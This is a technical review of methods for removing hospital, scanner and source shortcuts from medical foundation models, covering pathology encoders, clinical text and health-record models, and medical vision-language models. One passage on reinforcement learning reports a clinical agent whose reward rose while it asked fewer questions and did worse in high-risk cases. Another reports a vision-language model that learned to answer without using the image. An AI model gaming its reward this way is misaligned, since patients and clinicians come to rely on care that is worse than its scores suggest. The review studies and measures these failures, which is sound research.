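The team trained every encoder three times on a 500-step schedule, checking the robustness index every 50 steps and stopping once it had levelled off. All 21 chosen versions came from steps 100 to 200, while the learning rate was still rising to its planned maximum. By then, training had processed 180,000 to 360,000 images, less than half the number of tiles available. A full run took one to eight hours on one graphics processor, with a second for the checks.

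So the original encoders probably already contained most of the information needed to recognise tissue across scanners, and a brief update was enough to make it usable. This is consistent with results on chest X-rays, where training a new head on a frozen encoder often recovered much of the performance lost to a shortcut.

### Results on seven encoders

The table shows each encoder before and after SPECTRA. The gene-expression column gives the average correlation between predicted and measured activity of 50 genes in nine tasks. The slide column gives the average AUROC over 38 tasks, such as predicting mutations or tumour grade, from CPTAC, a US cancer collection. Calibration error is in percentage points, and lower is better.

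| Encoder | Robustness index | Gene expression | Slide tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 0.375 → 0.391 | 0.649 → 0.687 | 3.8 → 3.9 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 → 0.888 | 0.383 → 0.395 | 0.660 → 0.678 | 5.8 → 4.4 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 0.414 → 0.424 | 0.675 → 0.698 | 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.908 | 0.395 → 0.412 | 0.664 → 0.690 | 2.9 → 3.8 |
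| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 0.415 → 0.423 | 0.673 → 0.690 | 4.0 → 3.5 |
| Virchow | 0.815 → 0.890 | 0.406 → 0.408 | 0.661 → 0.684 | 4.5 → 4.0 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 0.403 → 0.409 | 0.679 → 0.688 | 4.0 → 4.5 |

The robustness index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366, with the largest gains for the encoders that started lowest. These gains are somewhat inflated because the team used the same index to choose when to stop training, but it did not use the other columns for that choice. Scores for gene expression and slide tasks rose less, but they rose on every encoder, although Virchow's gain in gene expression is within the variation between repeated runs.

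The encoders also got better at matching tissue under the 41 combinations kept out of training. Given a tile and 256 candidates, they found the correct counterpart on a different scanner 75% to 98% of the time before SPECTRA and over 99% afterwards. With a different stain, the range rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, since the two sections contain different cells. The test used tissue locations that also appeared in training, so it is stronger evidence about new scanners and stains than about new patients.

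Calibration got worse on four of the seven encoders, and on three of those the change was larger than the variation between repeated runs. Much of the increase in calibration error came from BRACS, a set of breast-tissue images with only 570 test cases. Without BRACS, the error still rose on average for Midnight-12k and UNI2-h. A developer who adopts an adapted encoder should therefore recalibrate the classifier built on it. Few studies in this field would detect such a change, since only ten of the 705 that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed reported any evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

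### A lost shortcut or lost biology

Performance got consistently worse on one task, TCGA-uniform, in which a model sorts tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive, into 32 cancer types. The SPECTRA team tested seven encoders with three kinds of classifier, and scores fell in 20 of the 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points.

The fall could be a good sign, because the encoder may have stopped using the institution to guess the cancer type. More than 140 institutions supplied the archive, and each site code stands for one institution and one cancer type. An institution can have several codes, so recognising its scanner and stain narrows down the cancer type but does not determine it. The test tiles come from the same archive, so this shortcut also works in the test and inflates the score. An encoder that has lost it would score lower on the test but do no worse at a new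 hospital.

Another possibility is that SPECTRA erased real signs of disease. Its training treats neighbouring sections as identical, which pushes the encoder to ignore differences between them, including biological ones. Colour intensity can also carry diagnostic information, even though it varies with laboratory practices.

SPECTRA leaves the question open, but two of its other results are relevant. PathoROB includes tiles from the same archive, balanced so that the hospital does not predict the cancer type. Losing a hospital shortcut therefore cannot lower accuracy on these tiles. Accuracy still fell for six of the seven encoders, by 0.4 to 1.5 points, which suggests that they lost at least a little biological information. The size of this drop cannot be used to estimate the loss on TCGA-uniform, because distinguishing a few cancers is much easier than distinguishing 32.

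The second result is that grading squamous cell lung cancer, which means judging how abnormal the tumour looks, got worse on all seven encoders, with AUROC falling by 0.016 to 0.085. The average over the CPTAC tasks hides this drop. Grade depends on fine cellular detail that neighbouring sections do not share. But the hospital could also have helped to predict grade in this collection, so the evidence is only suggestive. A cleaner test would train on the archive and measure accuracy on the same cancers from hospitals that never contributed to it. If the original encoder also did better there, the adaptation would have removed something useful.

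With SPECTRA, nearest-neighbour classifiers lost 6.6 points on average on TCGA-uniform, while linear probes usually lost much less. On UNI2-h, the losses were 5.3 and 0.9 points respectively. Nearest neighbours depend on whatever dominates the representation, whereas a linear probe can pick out a weak direction and amplify it. SPECTRA therefore seems to have weakened some information without removing it entirely, and a head trained on biased data might find it again.

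### Similar results from an undisclosed method

Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv raised the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. Their preprint, released in July 2026, has no method section and does not disclose the loss, the training images or which weights changed. Others therefore cannot repeat the procedure, but they can test the two adapted encoders that the team published.

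The results resemble SPECTRA's, with final robustness indices that differ by at most 0.03 on the five encoders that both teams adapted. The effect of fine-tuning is clearest in Phikon-v2. When the team clustered its representations of lymph-node tiles from five Dutch hospitals, the clusters at first matched the hospital and had no relation to whether a tile contained tumour. After fine-tuning, they matched the presence of tumour instead, even though none of the five hospitals had supplied training images. The older Phikon improved far less on the same tiles, from an index of 0.01 to 0.24.

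The preprint's abstract gives a 43% gain in performance across three benchmarks. That figure matches the average improvement in the encoders' combined rank among the 20 versions compared, and ranks exaggerate small differences. But the scores rose only from 54.9 to 56.6 on 63 slide-level tasks, and from 0.398 to 0.411 for gene expression. These are useful gains for encoders that were already strong, and they are evidence against a general trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Calibration improved on five encoders and worsened on the other five. UNI2-h's calibration improved here but worsened with SPECTRA, so alignment does not always worsen calibration.

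Filiot and colleagues also found that, on PLISM tiles with one stain, H-Optimus-0's embeddings formed a cloud for each scanner, and the clouds had similar shapes but different positions. This suggests that a scanner adds roughly the same vector to every tile's embedding, so subtracting that vector might be enough to remove the scanner's effect, though the team doubts it. In a separate test of matching tissue across scanners, the adapted encoder reached any given level of accuracy about eight layers earlier than the original, so fine-tuning had changed much more than the final output. This doesn't prove that subtraction would fail, and subtraction takes far less compute to try than fine-tuning.

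### Matched scans for a single task

A developer who needs only one classifier can leave the encoder frozen and use matched scans to train what sits on top of it. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, did this to predict mutations in EGFR, a gene that affects the choice of treatment in lung cancer. They scanned 323 tumour specimens on six machines and trained a small network between the encoder and the classifier. Their loss, ScanGen, is

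$$(1-\alpha)\, d_{\text{tissue}}^{\,2} + \alpha\, \max\big(0,\; r - d_{\text{scanner}}\big)^2$$

Here $d_{\text{tissue}}$ is the distance between two scans of the same specimen, and $d_{\text{scanner}}$ is the distance between two specimens scanned on the same machine. The first term pulls matching scans together. The network could minimize that term alone by giving every slide the same representation, so the second term pushes different specimens apart until they are a distance $r$ apart. The developer adds this loss to the ordinary loss for predicting mutations, which in this case was computed on 1,144 slides from public collections.

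The team measured disagreement between scanners using the model's output before it was converted to a probability. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of this output across scanners by the absolute value of its mean. The figures below come from 224 specimens kept out of training.

| Encoder | AUROC for EGFR mutation | Variation across scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 → 0.768 | 0.389 → 0.121 |
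| UNI | 0.733 → 0.744 | 0.401 → 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 → 0.758 | 0.443 → 0.206 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 → 0.770 | 0.450 → 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 → 0.835 | 0.324 → 0.215 |

Both measures improved on every encoder, though the reduction in variation ranged from 69% for Phikon to 8% for Prov-GigaPath. Accuracy depended more on the encoder than on the ScanGen loss, since H-Optimus-0 without ScanGen was more accurate than every other encoder with it.

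The measure of variation can fall even when the scanners agree no better, because it shrinks as the mean output grows. If a specimen's outputs on two scanners are 0.5 and 1.5, the variation is 0.5. Adding 2 to both outputs leaves the difference between them unchanged but lowers the variation to 0.17. Some of the reported improvement could come from such a shift. The share of patients whose predicted mutation status changes with the scanner would be easier to interpret.

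ScanGen also has to be retrained for each task, because the network that removes the scanner's influence learns to predict EGFR mutations at the same time. SPECTRA instead uses one adapted encoder for every task, which is a weakness if the adaptation has removed information that is useful for one of them.

### Making the hospital hard to predict

Most hospitals have no matched scans, but they do know where each slide came from. Adversarial training uses only this label and the diagnosis. Zhang and Luber (2025), in *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*, put a small trainable network, the adapter, on top of a frozen encoder. Two classifiers use the adapter's output, one to predict the disease and one to predict the hospital. Each classifier tries to lower its own loss, while the adapter tries to lower

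$$L_{\text{disease}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{hospital}}$$

The minus sign means that the adapter is trained to make the hospital classifier fail. A gradient reversal layer does this by flipping the sign of the classifier's training signal before it reaches the adapter. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the team trained on 4,029 small patches of two kinds of breast cancer from four hospitals. For the encoder UNI, the AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.579 for identifying the hospital and from 0.982 to 0.961 for identifying the disease.

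AUROC for disease classification fell on nine of the 11 encoders tested, although accuracy roughly matched the abstract's description of disease performance as "maintained or improved". The task was also easier than real diagnosis, because the team kept only patches that another model, CONCH, had classified correctly with high confidence. The published version, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026), claims that the method is particularly effective at unseen hospitals.

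The fall in hospital AUROC may overstate how much information disappeared. After training, the hospital classifier was 22% accurate for UNI and 13% for Virchow, while always naming the hospital with the most patches would give 30%. A classifier that finds no signal should do about as well as guessing. The lower accuracies may reflect which slides happened to land in the test sets, or the adapter may have been trained to make this particular classifier fail. A safer test is to train a new hospital classifier on the final features. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that claims of invariance often lack such measurements.

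When hospitals have different disease rates, no good classifier can satisfy total invariance, which requires features to carry no information about the hospital. Training the adapter then involves a tradeoff between hiding the hospital and detecting the tumour, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Zhang and Luber reduced this conflict by selecting similar numbers of cases from each hospital and disease. Where that is impossible, the hospital classifier should work separately within each diagnosis, so that information about the disease doesn't help it identify the hospital.

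Huang and colleagues (2025), in a *Nature Communications* paper on knowledge-guided adaptation of pathology models, took a related route called an information bottleneck. In its general form, this method trains a representation $Z$ of an image $X$ with label $Y$ to maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards information about the diagnosis, and the second charges for information of any kind. A scanner signature unrelated to the diagnosis costs something and earns nothing, so training discards it. But a signature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data earns its place, which is exactly the case of a shortcut. The general form is therefore not enough. According to Filiot and colleagues, Huang's version separates out the effects of hospital and patient demographics and leaves the encoder frozen. Methods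 of this family generally need hospital labels and serve one task at a time.

### Correcting colours and features

The oldest remedy, stain normalisation, adjusts each slide's colours to match a reference before the encoder processes the image. Reinhard's method matches the average and spread of the colours, and Macenko's estimates how much of each dye is present and recolours the tissue accordingly. Neither method corrects differences in sharpness, resolution or file compression. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* found that hospital signatures remained after stain normalisation and dominated the distances between representations. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (2026), neither Reinhard's nor Macenko's method had a consistent effect on accuracy at a new hospital.

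Batch correction changes the representations instead. The simplest version subtracts each hospital's average representation from those of its slides, as the near-constant scanner offsets on PLISM would suggest. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) tested this on slides of stomach tissue. The subtraction reduced the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour hospital classifier from 0.910 to 0.709; always guessing the largest hospital would score 0.52. Two more elaborate corrections, which also adjust how the features vary together, reduced it to 0.587 and 0.570. But slide classification was slightly worse with them, scoring 0.814 and 0.825 against 0.827 with simple subtraction, so most of the hospital information that remained after simple subtraction was evidently harmless.

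Like adversarial training, subtracting each hospital's average can remove information about disease when disease rates differ between hospitals. If 90% of one hospital's slides and 10% of another's show tumour, and tumour moves the representation by a vector $t$, then the first hospital's average contains $0.9t$ and the second's contains $0.1t$. Subtraction removes these along with the scanner's effect.

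| Slide | Before (scanner effect left out) | After subtracting the hospital's average |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, first hospital | $t$ | $0.1t$ |
| Normal, first hospital | $0$ | $-0.9t$ |
| Tumour, second hospital | $t$ | $0.9t$ |
| Normal, second hospital | $0$ | $-0.1t$ |

A tumour slide from the first hospital is now only $0.2t$ from a normal slide from the second. If both hospitals had the same proportion of tumour slides, the distance would have stayed at $t$. A developer can avoid this problem by calculating each hospital's average from comparable slides, such as normal tissue only.

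This may help explain Carretero and colleagues' mixed results with ComBat, a standard correction that adjusts each feature's average and spread for each hospital. With the encoder CONCH and one way of pooling patches, ComBat raised their summary score for lymph-node metastases from 66.2 to 74.0 but lowered the score for breast cancer subtypes from 90.5 to 86.1. It made almost no difference on average across four datasets.

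Other corrections have done better. *Discrepancy Minimization* trains on labelled slides from one hospital and unlabelled slides from another, and penalises differences between the two sets of features. Accuracy on small patches rose by between 3.2% and 10.8%, and the method helped in 93% of the hospital pairs tested. But its standard set-up used equal numbers of each class at both hospitals, which a developer can't arrange when one hospital's slides are unlabelled.

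Lee, Gallardo and Kanan (2026), in *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading*, compared ways to correct for differences between hospitals in immunohistochemistry, where a stain marks a particular protein. Across 12 combinations of encoder and hospital pair, rescaling each feature separately worked better than a more complex method that also matches correlations between features. A new correction to the images outperformed well-known stain normalisation methods, and the two kinds of correction could complement each other. Normalisation can also do harm in immunohistochemistry, because pathologists often grade the strength of the stain, and a method that makes all slides equally dark would remove that information.

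| Method | What the developer needs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stain normalisation | A reference image | The image |
| Batch correction | Several slides from every hospital, including new ones | The representation |
| Adversarial training | Hospital and disease labels | A small network after the encoder |
| ScanGen | Matched scans and disease labels | A small network after the encoder |
| SPECTRA | Matched scans | The encoder |

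Subtracting each hospital's average takes minutes, so it is a sensible baseline for the other methods. A developer without matched scans can imitate them by altering copies of images. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA variant on strongly altered copies, and the resulting features showed fewer signs of their source dataset.

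### Variation missing from the pairs

Training on pairs penalises the encoder only for responding to differences that the pairs contain. If the pairs differ only in scanner and stain, the loss doesn't constrain the encoder's response to anything else. Carloni and colleagues found a similar limit among scanners. When they trained ScanGen on only some of their six machines and tested it on all six, agreement improved with each machine added, up to five. Training with three machines reduced the variation by 27% on average. The least successful selections most often included two similar models from one manufacturer, while the best always included machines from different manufacturers. A developer with a small budget should therefore scan slides on a few very different machines.

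PLISM covers seven scanners but only one block of tissue, prepared at one institution, so all its images share the same surgery, chemical preservation and patients. Hospitals differ in all of these, and in how severe their cases are and how their pathologists label them. SPECTRA brought most encoders to a robustness index of about 0.9, whatever their starting point. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences that rescanning a slide can't capture. Alignment also doesn't change the training labels. If one hospital supplies most of the cancers, a classifier can still learn to associate any remaining trace of that hospital with cancer, so the data may need rebalancing as well.

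Matched images are also much harder to get outside pathology. Repeating a chest X-ray on a second machine exposes the patient to more radiation, and the patient will have moved and breathed in between. Films taken before and after a doctor inserts a chest drain are paired, but the lung also changes between them. An encoder trained to give both films the same representation would learn to ignore the lung's re-expansion, which the doctor wants to see, as well as the drain.

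## Adapting language models and health-record models

Clinical notes and coded records contain features specific to the hospital that produced them, even though they have no stain or scanner noise. Models that answer questions about images are also vulnerable because the wording of a question can give away the answer. Researchers have tested fewer remedies on these models than on image classifiers.

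### Cues in notes, codes and questions

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, list cues that can predict an outcome without reflecting the patient's condition. These cues include note templates, section headings, separators, repeated boilerplate and local coding habits. A model can also learn to predict death from an abbreviation if only one hospital uses it and more patients die there than elsewhere.

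Coded records list diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures, so they reflect what staff ordered and billed for as well as the patient's condition. Suppose one hospital measures lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, in every emergency patient, and another measures it only when a doctor suspects sepsis. At the second hospital, the order itself is real evidence of sepsis, whatever the result. A model that learned this would raise false alarms at the first hospital.

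Notes also mention the patient's age, sex and sometimes ethnicity. These descriptors matter for some diagnoses and not for others, so a robustness specification has to list the relevant ones for each task.

Text is easier to edit than images. A developer can change a template or descriptor, keep the clinical facts the same and see whether the prediction changes. Erasing a drain from an image to run a similar test might leave a smudge.

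### Inferring the label from the source

Developers often pool notes from several hospitals to get enough data. If the hospitals differ both in how they write and in how often the label is positive, a model can recognise the hospital and infer the label from it. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this confounding by provenance. The study used 4,405 social-history sections from two sources, labelled for drug abuse. The label was positive in 41.1% of the notes from the University of Washington and 19.8% of those from MIMIC, a public intensive-care database. The difference probably reflects how the annotators chose notes rather than how common drug abuse was at each place.

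The remedy they tested estimates the risk once for each possible source $z$ and averages the results, using each source's share of the training data as its weight:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

Suppose hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of notes, and 60% of A's notes and 20% of B's are positive. A relevant phrase appears in two thirds of positive notes and one third of negative ones, so its presence doubles the odds that a note is positive and its absence halves them. A model that recognises the hospital from its template gives a note with the phrase a 75% risk if it comes from A and 33% if it comes from B. The adjusted risk is 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 33%, or 54%, for both hospitals. The last column shows the true risks if the hospitals' rates later swap.

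| Note | Unadjusted | Adjusted | True risk after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, phrase | 75% | 54% | 33% |
| A, no phrase | 43% | 27% | 11% |
| B, phrase | 33% | 54% | 75% |
| B, no phrase | 11% | 27% | 43% |

The unadjusted model ranks a note from A that lacks the phrase above a note from B that contains it, while the adjusted model ranks notes by the phrase alone. The adjusted model can be used without knowing where a new note came from, unlike the recalibration that Kina and Petersen used for drains.

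This works only if the model separates the effect of the source from the effect of the text. Ding and colleagues therefore add the source to the text representation as extra inputs, with a value of 10 instead of the usual 1. Because a small weight on these inputs has a large effect, a classifier that penalises large weights will tend to capture the source's influence through them rather than through words typical of the hospital.

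In the training data, 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes were positive; these rates varied in the test data. With representations from Sentence-BERT, a small pretrained language model, the adjustment raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.04 to 0.06 when the positive notes came mostly from MIMIC. When Washington supplied an even larger share of the positive notes than in training, the adjustment lowered the area by 0.01 to 0.02. This loss is expected because the source then predicted the label better than it had in training.

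In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger pretrained models make the adjustment unnecessary. They trained linear classifiers on frozen representations from Sentence-BERT and Llama 2, then measured how steeply performance changed as the link between source and label moved away from its training value. In one setting, the adjustment cut the slope for Sentence-BERT from 0.035 to 0.005. Llama 2 started with flatter slopes and gained less. But its unadjusted slope of 0.012 was only slightly better than the 0.016 of a classifier based on which words occurred, so pretraining had given little protection.

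### Balancing compared with newer methods

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with a broad comparison of remedies. In training, about 80% of the texts from one source and 20% of those from the other were positive, and the main test reversed these rates. The table gives worst-group accuracy in that test for some methods.

| Method | Drug abuse (notes) | Death (notes) | Hate speech (online posts) |
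|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Group DRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial training | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Simply balancing the labels within each source gave the most reliable gains. Every method in the table, including ERM, already drew equal numbers of texts from each source in every batch, but that alone did not remove the link between source and label. Stopping ERM earlier did not help either, since its accuracy on the reversed test stayed well below its accuracy on the familiar mix throughout training.

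Predictions of death were poor even after balancing. The best methods in the table reached 0.47, below the roughly 0.5 that random guessing would score in every group, since half of the cases were positive. The reversal harmed predictions of drug abuse much less, probably because a social history often states whether the patient uses drugs.

The toolkit also includes the averaging formula. Tan and colleagues recommend it and DAPPER, a 2025 method, for models that prove sensitive to the source. Their main comparison includes neither, so it is unclear whether either beats simple balancing.

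### Suppressing templates inside a language model

Balancing requires the source of each note to be known, but doesn't identify which words reveal it. Mu and Chen instead looked for the cues inside the model. They fine-tuned two pretrained clinical text encoders to predict from discharge notes which patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Only 1,830 of the 49,832 notes were for patients who did.

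Much as Fel and colleagues did for chest X-rays, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the encoder and had a language model judge each one, here from the ten passages that activated it most. They suppressed a feature only if three separate runs all classed it as an artefact of formatting or de-identification with no relation to death. If $h_t$ is the encoder's internal vector for a piece of text, $z_{t,j}$ the strength of feature $j$ there and $d_j$ its direction, the corrected vector is

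$$\tilde h_t = h_t - \sum_{j \in \text{artefacts}} z_{t,j}\, d_j$$

The layers below this point stay frozen, and fine-tuning trains the layers above it on the corrected vectors.

The AUROC rose in five of the eight main set-ups and fell slightly in the other three. The largest gain was from 0.832 to 0.858, with the ClinicalBERT encoder. Deleting the visible artefacts from the notes before fine-tuning took far less work and gave 0.855 in the same set-up, but it helped less consistently in others.

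These scores are weak evidence of robustness. The training and test notes came from one institution, so a working shortcut would help on both, and removing it should lower the score. The scores rose instead, which suggests that the suppressed features were mostly noise that the model had been overfitting. That is worth fixing, but it is a different problem from relying on shortcuts. Mu and Chen call for tests at other institutions and for clinicians to check which features the method suppresses.

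Related problems can arise in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own answers or actions and the developer rewards the good ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) applied it to agents already fine-tuned on examples. For medication refills, further training raised the total reward, but the agent asked fewer questions and did worse in high-risk cases. In a diagnostic task with biased training data, the fine-tuned agent could do well on average but still have a rare, dangerous weakness, which reinforcement learning did not reliably fix. The paper suggests adding targeted examples, balancing the cases by risk or rewarding performance in each subgroup, much as one would for an image classifier.

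Neither study tests whether the answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail of a patient's case is changed. Published tests of this kind on clinical language models, before and after fine-tuning, are hard to find, even though they are easy to run on text.

### Health-record models at other hospitals

A health-record foundation model learns from long sequences of coded events, often by predicting the next one. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) says that performance routinely drops substantially at new institutions. It warns that fine-tuning on all of a new hospital's data may overfit to that hospital's artefacts, and proposes adapting only on types of patient that the original hospital also treated. Nobody seems to have worked out how much the two hospitals' patients must overlap for this to work better than training a new model.

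*When Validation Fails* (2025) shows how much performance can drop in a new database, though it tested an older kind of model, an ensemble, rather than a foundation model. The ensemble, trained to predict blood pressure from health records, explained about 25% of the variation in systolic pressure in its original database. In a second database, a version restricted to the 16 features available in both had an $R^2$ of −0.115, worse than predicting the average for everyone. The paper does not separate the effect of shortcuts from the effects of differences in patients and measurements.

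High accuracy in one population doesn't show that a model avoids spurious correlations. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports that a model with 2.4 billion parameters predicted liver cancer in US patients with an AUROC of 0.931, against 0.743 for the better of two conventional tree-based methods. The model may have learned more about how the disease develops or more about which tests doctors order once they suspect it, and AUROC can't distinguish between these explanations.

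The same doubt applies to *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (2026). Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning improved predictions across several tasks, and the patient histories the model generated became more realistic. But all the tests used a single dataset, and a model that imitates those histories more closely also imitates local ordering habits more closely.

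Holding out whole hospitals is a better design. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025) trained on four regional hospitals and tested on two others, one small and one medium-sized. Hospitals in one region may still share record systems and billing rules, so testing in another region or country would be a harder test.

### Questions answered without the image

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. A tester can check whether it uses the image by asking the same question with the image missing, blank or replaced by another.

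*MIRAGE* (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical. Four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer without images. Part of this accuracy is due to chance. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time with the image would keep more than 60% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

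These were general-purpose models, and studying adaptation requires comparing a model before and after it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, with two versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions, one with text alone and the other with text and images. The training rewarded correct answers, and the test used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks.

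The clearest result comes from PMC-VQA, whose training questions were used to train the second version. The model's accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the right image, from 29% to 48% with a grey rectangle in its place, and from 25% to 44% with the wrong image. The model therefore seems to have learned mostly how to answer such questions without using the image.

Some of the paper's other claims go too far. Zafar and colleagues conclude that 60.2% of this version's answers ignored the image, because only 39.8% changed when the image did, over all four benchmarks. But an answer can also stay the same because it is correct for both images. If "yes" is right for half the images, a perfect model would change its answer only half the time after a random swap. The comparison with the original model, which changed 48.2% of its answers, is more informative. On pathology questions, the text-only version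 did better with wrong images than with right ones (65% against 56%), but that difference could be due to chance.

A side effect of fine-tuning on example answers is that a model can lose the ability to mark the relevant area of an image. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026), this fine-tuning raised the same base model's score on open questions about radiology images from 37.2 to 80.0. But when asked to draw a box around the relevant area, the fine-tuned model produced no usable box in 418 requests and gave replies such as "Left Lung". It may still have used the image, but a doctor could no longer check which part. Adding some training examples with boxes preserved both abilities.

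Developers don't always test the fine-tuned model for shortcuts. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) found that removing the image lowered its baseline models' scores by 6.9 to 19.6 percentage points. It did not test its own fine-tuned models this way, on the grounds that fine-tuning might have changed how much they relied on the image and made them favour certain answer positions. A shortcut audit needs to measure those changes. The removed-image test would also suit a specification for a report-drafting assistant, such as the MRI example by Xian and colleagues.

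### Rewarding answers that depend on the image

If rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, a developer can change the reward. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, trained a LoRA version of the same model, called CORAL, with the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\hat a(x) = y] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[\hat a(x) \ne \hat a(x^-)]$$

$\hat a(x)$ is the model's answer with the right image, $y$ is the correct answer, and $x^-$ is a similar-looking image with a different correct answer. Each bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if not. The table covers the same 400 questions as before.

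| Model | Correct, right image | Correct, grey image | Correct, no image | Answers that change with an altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 34.5% | 48.2% |
| Trained on text | 56.3% | 44.8% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 46.3% | 54.8% | 39.7% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

CORAL was the most accurate model. It was also the least likely to answer a question correctly with an altered image but incorrectly with the real one, doing so on 6% of questions against 14% for the original model. But it changed its answer less often than any other model, although the reward was meant to have the opposite effect. Having an image rather than none raised the original model's score by 22 points and CORAL's by 12.5, though the original model may have scored low without an image partly because it declined to answer. Three of the four benchmarks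 also supplied training data, so some of CORAL's accuracy gain may come from familiarity with them.

The team's choice of image pairs may explain the disappointing result. As they describe it, two images could be paired if their correct answers differed, even if the answers were to different questions. The original question might then have the same correct answer for both images. Some pairs had a similarity of 1.00, so they may even have been the same image with two different questions. Rewarding the model for changing its answer in such cases teaches it nothing useful. A safer reward would require the model to answer the same question correctly for both images.

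Zafar and colleagues also describe the altered images differently in their two papers, as images from other questions in the first and as scrambled versions of the same image in the second, yet they report identical accuracies for the original model. Until they explain the discrepancy, the last column is only a rough guide.

### A group penalty for glaucoma

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, brought group objectives to this kind of model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA on 7,000 images of the back of the eye and tested it on 2,000 more. One version added a penalty for unequal accuracy across ethnic groups:

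$$\text{average loss} + \lambda\left(\max_s A_s - \min_s A_s\right)$$

where $A_s$ is the average probability that the model gives to the correct diagnosis in group $s$. Another version gave patients in small groups up to ten times the weight. The paper reports that this reweighting cut the accuracy gap by 69%, while the penalty at its main setting, $\lambda = 0.5$, widened it. The percentages correspond to very few patients.

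| Training | Correct, Hispanic (of 76) | Correct, ethnicity unknown (of 108) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 43 | 57 | 3.80 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 44 | 56 | 6.04 |
| Reweighting | 41 | 57 | 1.17 |

The entire 69% reduction comes from two fewer correct diagnoses among Hispanic patients, who had been the best-served group. The penalty's apparent failure comes from one more correct diagnosis in one group and one fewer in the other. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 1.0, the gap was about 2 points, which looks more like random variation than an effect of the penalty. Gu and colleagues trained each version only once, and every version was about 53% accurate, which is close to guessing and only slightly better than the 50% the model scored before training.

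The penalty may also have had little effect because training processed only two patients at a time. About 90% of patients were in the majority group, so more than four fifths of these pairs would contain only one group and have no gap to penalise. Even a working penalty would address unequal accuracy between ethnic groups rather than the model's reliance on a spurious cue for glaucoma.

### Which remedies have reached these models

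| Remedy | Tests outside image classifiers |
|---|---|
| Balancing labels within each source | Clinical notes, with the most consistent gains |
| Averaging predictions over sources | Clinical notes, with gains when the link between source and label reverses |
| Group DRO, Just Train Twice, deep feature reweighting | Clinical notes, with small or uneven gains |
| Adversarial training | Clinical notes, with little or no gain |
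| Suppressing internal features | Clinical notes from one institution |
| Group weights or a group penalty with LoRA | One vision-language model, inconclusive |
| Reward for changing the answer with the image | One vision-language model, mixed results |
| Recalibration by cue, score matching | None found; chest X-rays only |
| Outlines of the diseased area for a classifier | None found; images only |
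| Matched scans, stain correction | None found; images only |

The largest gap in evidence is for health-record foundation models. The closest evidence comes from Gourabathina and colleagues, whose low-rank correction improved worst-group accuracy on intensive-care records, but that experiment did not test moving a foundation model between hospitals.

Two of the image remedies should be easy to try on text. A hospital can recalibrate by source because it always knows where its records came from. Matched pairs, which in pathology require rescanning slides, could be made by rewriting a note in another hospital's template. A clinician would have to check that the rewriting left the medical facts unchanged.

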